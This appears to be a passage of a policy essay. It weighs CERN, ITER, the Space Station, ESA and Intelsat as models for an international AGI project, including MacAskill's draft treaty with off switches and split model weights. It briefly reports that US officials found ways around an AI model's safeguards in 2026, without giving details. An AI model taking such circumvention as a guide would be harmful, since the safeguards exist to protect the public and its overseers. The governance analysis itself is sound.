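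The negotiators settled the dispute by leaving "peaceful purposes" undefined. The 1988 agreement reserves the station for such purposes, and each partner decides whether a proposed use of its own module is peaceful. In separate letters, the partners acknowledged that the United States could use its own modules and the shared equipment for national security. Canada contributed only shared equipment, so it could not block such use. It negotiated a clause requiring NASA to buy it out if a dispute could not be settled. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland dropped out shortly before the signing. They said the reason was money, though all three were neutral countries.

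Cooperation on the space station continued, largely on American terms. The partners accepted those terms because they had no other way to get a station, while the United States could have built one without them. Military stakes may do less damage to a project with one dominant member, but the members of such a project don't have equal control. That would be a poor precedent for anyone who wants an AGI project to spread power widely.

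### China shut out, Russia kept in

China said in 2007 that it hoped to join the Space Station. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China unless lawmakers specifically allowed it. Supporters of the ban feared that China would acquire technology useful for missiles. China then built its own station, Tiangong, and sent the first crew there in 2021.

The same fear had helped to bring Russia into the space station project in 1993. Concern about a dangerous technology can therefore lead countries to include a rival or to exclude one. The choice also depends on the technology, since the United States and China were building ITER together throughout the years when American law kept China off the station.

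Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested all four projects at once:

- **CERN** let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024, which ended the work there of hundreds of scientists from Russian institutes. It kept a separate agreement with an international nuclear institute near Moscow, in which Russia is the leading member.
- **ESA** ended its partnership with Russia on a Mars rover, Rosalind Franklin, only months before the planned launch. ESA now plans to launch it in 2028.
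- **ITER** kept Russia as a member, and a large Russian-made magnet reached the site in early 2023.
- **The Space Station** partners kept flying together. Russia announced in 2022 that it would leave after 2024, then stayed.

In July 2026 the head of Roscosmos said that Russia and the United States had agreed to operate the International Space Station together through 2030 (The Moscow Times, *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030*, 2026). The Russian military broadcaster Звезда reported that the two sides signed nothing at the time (*Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года*, 2026). In November they extended their agreement to fly astronauts and cosmonauts on each other's spacecraft, a NASA spokesman confirmed (Lenta.ru, *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС*, 2026).

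These outcomes are almost the reverse of what the simple rule predicts. Particle physics has little military value, yet CERN broke with Russia, while the partners in human spaceflight, which shares much of its technology with missiles, stayed together. How hard it was to separate explains the pattern better. CERN could run its accelerators without Russia. On the Space Station, Russian engines help to hold the orbit and American solar panels supply power to the Russian section, so neither side could easily leave and keep a working station. ITER's members needed parts that only Russia was making. The Mars rover fits this explanation less well, because ESA gave up a finished spacecraft and accepted years of delay.

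### Fusion moves closer to the market

Under the ITER agreement, members must license inventions made in the project to one another free of charge for publicly funded fusion research, but they may charge for commercial use. The agreement gives more protection to knowledge that a member already had when it joined. Much of the practical skill also stays with the companies that make each member's parts. Fuel breeding remained outside the joint design.

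For decades these limits mattered little because nobody had a fusion plant to sell, but that has begun to change. By mid-2025 private fusion companies had raised almost $10 billion. One of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is building a machine near Boston that it hopes will produce net fusion energy long before ITER does. China is building its own new reactor at Hefei and in 2025 created a state fusion company with about $2 billion in capital.

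No member has left ITER over the rise of competing fusion projects, and in 2024 its staff began holding workshops to pass on what they had learned to private companies. Commercial hopes only partly explain the competitors' growth. Better superconducting magnets have also made smaller machines practical, and ITER's delays have given others time to catch up. ITER's founders saw it as the single route to fusion power, but it now looks more like a shared laboratory operating while others compete to get there first.

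### ESA's security role

ESA's founding convention commits it to a space programme "for exclusively peaceful purposes" (Uradni list, Slovenia's official gazette, 2024). For 50 years the agency presented itself as purely civilian and disavowed any link to defence, according to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025). In November 2025, ministers from its member states, meeting in Bremen, approved €1.35 billion for European Resilience from Space, the first ESA programme meant to support defence. Its initial work includes a network of observation satellites and navigation services from low orbit. By mid-2026, officials had agreed on the main performance requirements for the observation system, according to Aviation Week's *European Earth Observation Requirements Sign-Off Could Spur Extra Cash* (2026).

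ESA's members did not amend the convention. According to EMSNow's *Europe in Space*, the agency told a journalist that "exclusively peaceful" rules out only aggressive activities, and that members have always read it this way. The United States pressed essentially the same reading on its Space Station partners in the 1980s, when some of them had never officially accepted it. Persoz (2023) argues that treating "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" makes the principle meaningless. The claim that nothing has changed is also hard to reconcile with the press release in which ESA (2025) called the new mandate "an historic change".

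Military interests have so far increased ESA's funding. The Bremen meeting approved a total of €22.3 billion, a record and 17 per cent more than in 2022 after inflation. The members share worries about Russia and about relying on the United States, so their security interests align. The programme is also optional (ESA, 2025). A neutral country such as Austria or Ireland can opt out without leaving the agency, a choice that Sweden and Switzerland did not have with ELDO.

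### Against a simple rule

| Case | What raised the stakes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom | Nuclear weapons and reactor sales | Shrank to research and regulation |
| ELDO | Missile technology and independent launches | Ended, and ESA took over the joint rocket |
| ESRO | Communications satellites | Carried on with optional programmes, then became part of ESA |
| Space Station, 1986–88 | American military research | Carried on, mostly on American terms |
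| Space Station and China | Fear of technology transfer | Excluded a rival, which built its own station |
| Space Station and Russia | War in Ukraine | Carried on |
| ITER | Prospect of commercial fusion | Carried on, with competitors beside it |
| CERN and Russia | War in Ukraine | Ended with Russia, carried on among members |
| ESA since 2025 | European defence | Carried on and grew |

Euratom and ELDO support the idea that high stakes break cooperation, but Ariane, Urenco, the Space Station and ESA's new programme are evidence against it. CERN's break with Russia suggests that cooperation can also fail when the stakes are low. Most of the cases fit a weaker claim, that high stakes make governments hold on to their own part of the work, and that the project suffers unless one member leads, the members want the same thing or they would lose too much by leaving.

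That claim includes three exceptions, which makes it easy to fit to nine cases after the fact. In a dissertation on space cooperation, the political scientist Eligar Sadeh lists four variables that theories of cooperation should consider: how power is distributed among the partners, how they perceive the risks, whether their preferences are compatible, and how the political and practical arrangements work. Even if each variable had only two possible values, there would be sixteen combinations to compare. The table has nine cases, many involving the same governments, and none concerns a technology that its owners expected to outperform human workers at almost everything.

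## Arguments that AGI's stakes make the comparison weak, and the replies

What governments will spend on a project is a rough guide to how much they think is at stake. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use it to separate two groups of large projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon landings each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peak. For an economy the size of America's in 2020, that would be some $80 billion a year. Projects that countries shared cost much less:

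| Project | Average cost per year | $80 billion is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | $400 million | 200 |
| Large Hadron Collider, construction | $475 million | about 170 |
| ITER, construction | just under $2 billion | just over 40 |
| International Space Station | $11–15 billion | 5 to 7 |

These ratios exaggerate the gap because they compare a peak with averages. Including the collider's running costs of more than $1 billion a year would also bring its ratio down to 80 or less. The Space Station is the difficult case for Levin and Maas, because its cost was within a factor of seven of Apollo's and both the United States and Russia took part. They attribute its lower cost to its lower strategic importance, and cite for comparison the F-35 fighter, which is expected to cost the United States about $16 billion a year for 60 years.

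Spending also depends on whether money can buy progress. Levin and Maas themselves say that the United States could have put 40 per cent of its GDP into nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because the science wasn't ready.

### Why a clear path could end cooperation

Levin and Maas use the term "runway" for the stage at which researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and only engineering problems remain, which many teams can attack at once. Before the runway, no government can buy AGI at any price. Cooperation brings good publicity and less competition, while a country that breaks away gains only modest things, such as better tools for cyberwarfare. On the runway, a government could sprint to AGI by spending enough, and it has to assume that its rivals could too. Even if no state wants domination, they then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which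 each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody raced.

Levin and Maas describe the mechanism in words, but it can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose a government values being first to AGI at *V*, thinks a crash programme would succeed with probability *p*, and gets a benefit *C* from staying in a joint project. It stays as long as *C* > *pV*. While *p* is close to zero, *pV* can stay below *C* even if *V* is enormous. When a roadmap appears, *p* jumps and pushes *pV* above *C*, so the government leaves even though *V* and *C* haven't changed.

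This is a reason both to agree early and to distrust an early agreement. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises another argument for starting early. At that stage nobody knows who will gain most, so nobody has much reason to hold out for better terms. But few people yet think the project important. An agreement that states sign because AGI seems remote may also collapse once AGI seems close, which is why Levin and Maas warn of a "false sense of security". To survive, the agreement would have to make leaving difficult before *p* rises, much as the Space Station's interdependent sections did.

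It may already be late for this. In 2020, Levin and Maas argued against a runway partly on the grounds that no AI laboratory had secured even several billion dollars a year. That is no longer true. But they expected incentives to change suddenly mainly if AGI depended on a few theoretical breakthroughs, and less so if progress came steadily from larger inputs. The steady growth of training budgets looks more like steady progress from inputs. If so, governments' willingness to share is more likely to erode over several years than to vanish in a month, which leaves some time to negotiate.

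### What is left of cost-sharing

By 2025 private investors had so far met the capital needs of frontier AI companies, which Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, described as soaring into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Levin and Maas's 2020 assumption that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" has therefore not held up.

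Levin and Maas also point out that the largest corporate research budgets were well above the annual cost of the Large Hadron Collider or ITER. Companies could have paid for such machines but had little profit to gain from them, which is partly why governments paid instead. AGI differs because the expected profits are its main attraction.

Cost is still a reason for European countries to pool resources. In *CERN for AI*, the think tank CFG judged the investment needed to compete in large general-purpose models too big for any single European government or company. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, it estimated that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. Those companies keep buying chips, so a European project that reached this number after 2026 would still be behind.

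The United States might again have reason to share costs if the project were large enough. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and thinks it might be politically hard to put that much into one project, let alone $10 trillion. He suggests that governments could also help in ways companies can't, by promising years ahead to buy huge numbers of chips, commissioning power plants and waiving planning rules for data centres. But the United States could do most of this without partners.

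### Investors instead of member states

Bostrom proposes using private wealth through an "open global investment" model. One or more companies would build AGI within rules set by the host government, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares. A company might issue shares with one, ten or a thousand votes each and reserve those with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The host would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks the present industry is already fairly close to this model.

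He gives several reasons for preferring it to a "CERN for AGI":

- Existing AI companies may object less to new shareholders than to a government project.
- Private money would replace most public funding.
- Courts have long experience of company law and property rights, while a new treaty organisation would be slow to set up and untested.
- An international staff, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would make it hard to stop spies from stealing models. Physicists at CERN do not have this problem.
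- A treaty organisation might not keep up with companies.

Bostrom writes that a CERN for AGI could be fairer to the world than an American Manhattan Project, and more acceptable to various great powers. But neither a CERN nor open investment would stop competitors unless states also agreed to ban them. If states ever became willing to do that, he argues, they might also accept a ban in favour of a company, though he allows that they might give up their own projects only for one they governed jointly.

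Bostrom also assesses fairness with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If all Americans, 4.2 per cent of humanity, owned AGI equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient for AGI ownership would be about 0.96. The calculation counts against an American national project but doesn't apply to one modelled on CERN, because the members of such a project could divide the benefits however they liked.

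How companies would respond to a joint project is largely a matter of opinion, and Bostrom says only that it "may" suit them less. Among company leaders, Hassabis is only a partial exception, because in his Davos remarks, reported in New Savanna, he assumed that his competitors would stop too.

### Military use and the events of June 2026

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), support the comparison with earlier joint projects but accept that military uses make AGI harder to share. AGI could improve intelligence analysis, strategic decisions, cyber attack and defence, drone control and weapons research. The United States might therefore refuse to share it, and even a willing government would face laws on exporting dual-use technology.

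One suggestion is to limit the founding members to countries that already trust one another with secrets, such as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Other countries could join with less access to the technology. AI might also make it possible to check that nobody was using a shared model for military purposes, and states might share more readily if AGI turned out to favour defence over attack. These last two possibilities are hopes about how the technology will develop. Governments could choose to keep the membership small, but that would leave out the rivals most likely to race.

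In June 2026 the American government showed how it might treat such a technology. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Cody 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, treats the controls as unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

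The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain while users could get similar capabilities elsewhere. By then OpenAI, under government pressure, had confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

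In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that two months later it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. An ally deciding whether to put billions into a joint project would want to know whether such sharing was allowed.

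The June order made no exception for allies. Had it applied to a laboratory staffed like CERN, it would have locked out most of the researchers. No catastrophe had preceded it. But it was reportedly meant to deal with faulty safeguards, it was short-lived, and it is evidence about only one administration. A treaty could forbid such orders, though a government that thought its security was at risk might break the treaty.

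The episode is just as much a problem for open investment, because under a similar order foreign shareholders would keep their dividends but lose access to the product. Bostrom foresaw that a host government might restrict sales, and that fear of this would lead rivals to keep building their own AI. He claims only that owning shares might make rivals somewhat less desperate to win.

### Intelsat as a precedent

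MacAskill and Hadshar's main reply is that governments have already shared a technology with great commercial and strategic value. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Governments expected such satellites to make money and to keep working after a nuclear attack destroyed other links. Rockets that launched them could also carry warheads.

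The United States led in this technology and could have built the network alone, but it chose partners for political reasons. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race, and a global satellite system was one of the answers he accepted. The US government wanted to offer the system to poorer countries before the Soviet Union offered them one. It also wanted to forestall AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States. AT&T was planning satellites in lower orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries. COMSAT, a private company that Congress created in August 1962, represented the United States and managed the system.

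Talks with other countries began after that, and in August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. MacAskill and Hadshar give three reasons for the speed. First, the United States was in a hurry. Second, it kept the negotiations small by leaving out the United Nations and developing countries, and the Europeans simplified them further by bargaining as a bloc. Third, because the agreement was interim, the parties could postpone their hardest disputes. The Europeans expected to be stronger once their own technology had improved, and the Americans accepted less influence in future in return for control at the start.

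Votes followed expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. Later members could hold at most 17 per cent between them, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, and MacAskill and Hadshar say that this kept the American share above 50.5 per cent. (The sums don't quite work, since 60.1 would shrink to 49.9. A starting share of 61 would fit.)

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent together, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent on some questions, including budgets and contracts, so the Europeans could no longer block a decision that everyone else supported. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

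Intelsat's first satellite flew in 1965, and the network covered every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT. Intelsat therefore reached its goal far faster than ITER, and the United States, its dominant member, gave up power when it had promised to.

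Intelsat differs from an AGI project in ways that both support and weaken its use as a model. MacAskill and Hadshar estimate today's satellite communications market at $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion. They argue that larger gains make agreement easier because even a small share is worth having. America also depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites. The most advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. This gives allies more bargaining power but could also prolong the talks. Governments owned much of the early satellite technology and all the American launchers, while companies own nearly all the chips used for AI.

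The difference in secrecy is the hardest to get around. Armed forces built their own classified satellites and left Intelsat with the civilian business, much as CERN's founders left out the reactor. Civilian and military uses are much harder to separate in a general AI model, since one system could design medicines and plan military operations. Intelsat also united allies against the Soviet Union, which set up a smaller rival network in 1971. It is therefore good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share a valuable technology with its allies, but no evidence that it will do so with its main competitor.

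### A plan kept ready for a shock

In January 2026, MacAskill turned the Intelsat model into a detailed proposal with a draft treaty. He described it as a work in progress and expected many details to be wrong.

| | Intelsat's interim terms, 1964 | MacAskill's proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Founders** | United States, European countries, Canada, Japan, Australia | Five Eyes countries, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany |
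| **American vote** | 60.1% | 52% |
| **Major decisions** | American votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| **Who builds** | Companies under contract | Companies under contract |
| **Permanent terms** | Took effect in 1973 | Due within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner |

The other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent of the equity. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that kept the rules, and further members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. America could settle ordinary questions alone. For major ones, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, it would need at least five other founders to agree. The draft treaty leaves out this requirement for other founders' support and requires only two-thirds of the votes. That would weaken the allies considerably, because companies could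 buy equity but not vote, so any equity they bought might raise America's share of the votes.

MacAskill adds physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country would have access to off switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Members would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the MAGIC proposal. Countries that refused to stop training frontier models would lose all trade in AI. China could join but not as a founder, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

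The United States would get money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips in return. If that were not enough, its partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or supply it to China instead. MacAskill admits that governments are far from considering such threats now, but expects them to behave differently if they think AGI is near and fear losing all their power to whoever gets it first.

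He tentatively considers the project feasible and desirable, though he worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He is more confident that someone should work out the details in advance, in case "some event triggers a sudden and large change in political sentiment". This is sensible, and ITER's founders benefited from similar groundwork, but it falls short of claiming that states can agree on AGI in calm times. His plan is the most detailed one modelled on a peacetime project, yet he expects governments to take it up, if at all, after something has changed their minds.

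### Red lines and inspection first

Some advocates of AI regulation argued in 2026 that a CERN for AI would distract governments from more useful work. They said the term has many meanings, but the version likely to be funded is a new public laboratory, which would start two or three generations behind the AI companies and do little for safety. They thought merging the leading companies into one project and pausing everything else would help much more, but that the companies' leaders would never agree. They wanted governments instead to negotiate red lines, limits that no developer may cross, and then set up an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear sites.

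This argument assumes that catastrophe could be only months or years away. If it is decades away, there is time to build a shared laboratory slowly and let it earn trust, as CERN did. The argument also assumes that safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. If researchers still don't know how to make powerful AI safe, or how to tell whether a model has crossed a red line, then a joint safety project like the one Ho and colleagues described would provide the missing research, and inspectors would need its results.

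Even if both premises are accepted, the case for inspection also depends on how it has worked in practice. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which contradicts advocates' claim that agreements come first and institutions follow. An analysis in Lawfare of how the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia concludes that plans for an AI version have to allow for the difficulties both agencies met. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage also uses the example of Iran to argue that inspectors could locate and examine the largest data centres, but that this would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

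The choice is also less stark than the word "distraction" implies, because some of the proposed projects would need inspectors. MAGIC and MacAskill's project both forbid large training runs elsewhere, so members would need some way to find out whether anyone was cheating. A public laboratory that merely joined the race could be built without inspectors.
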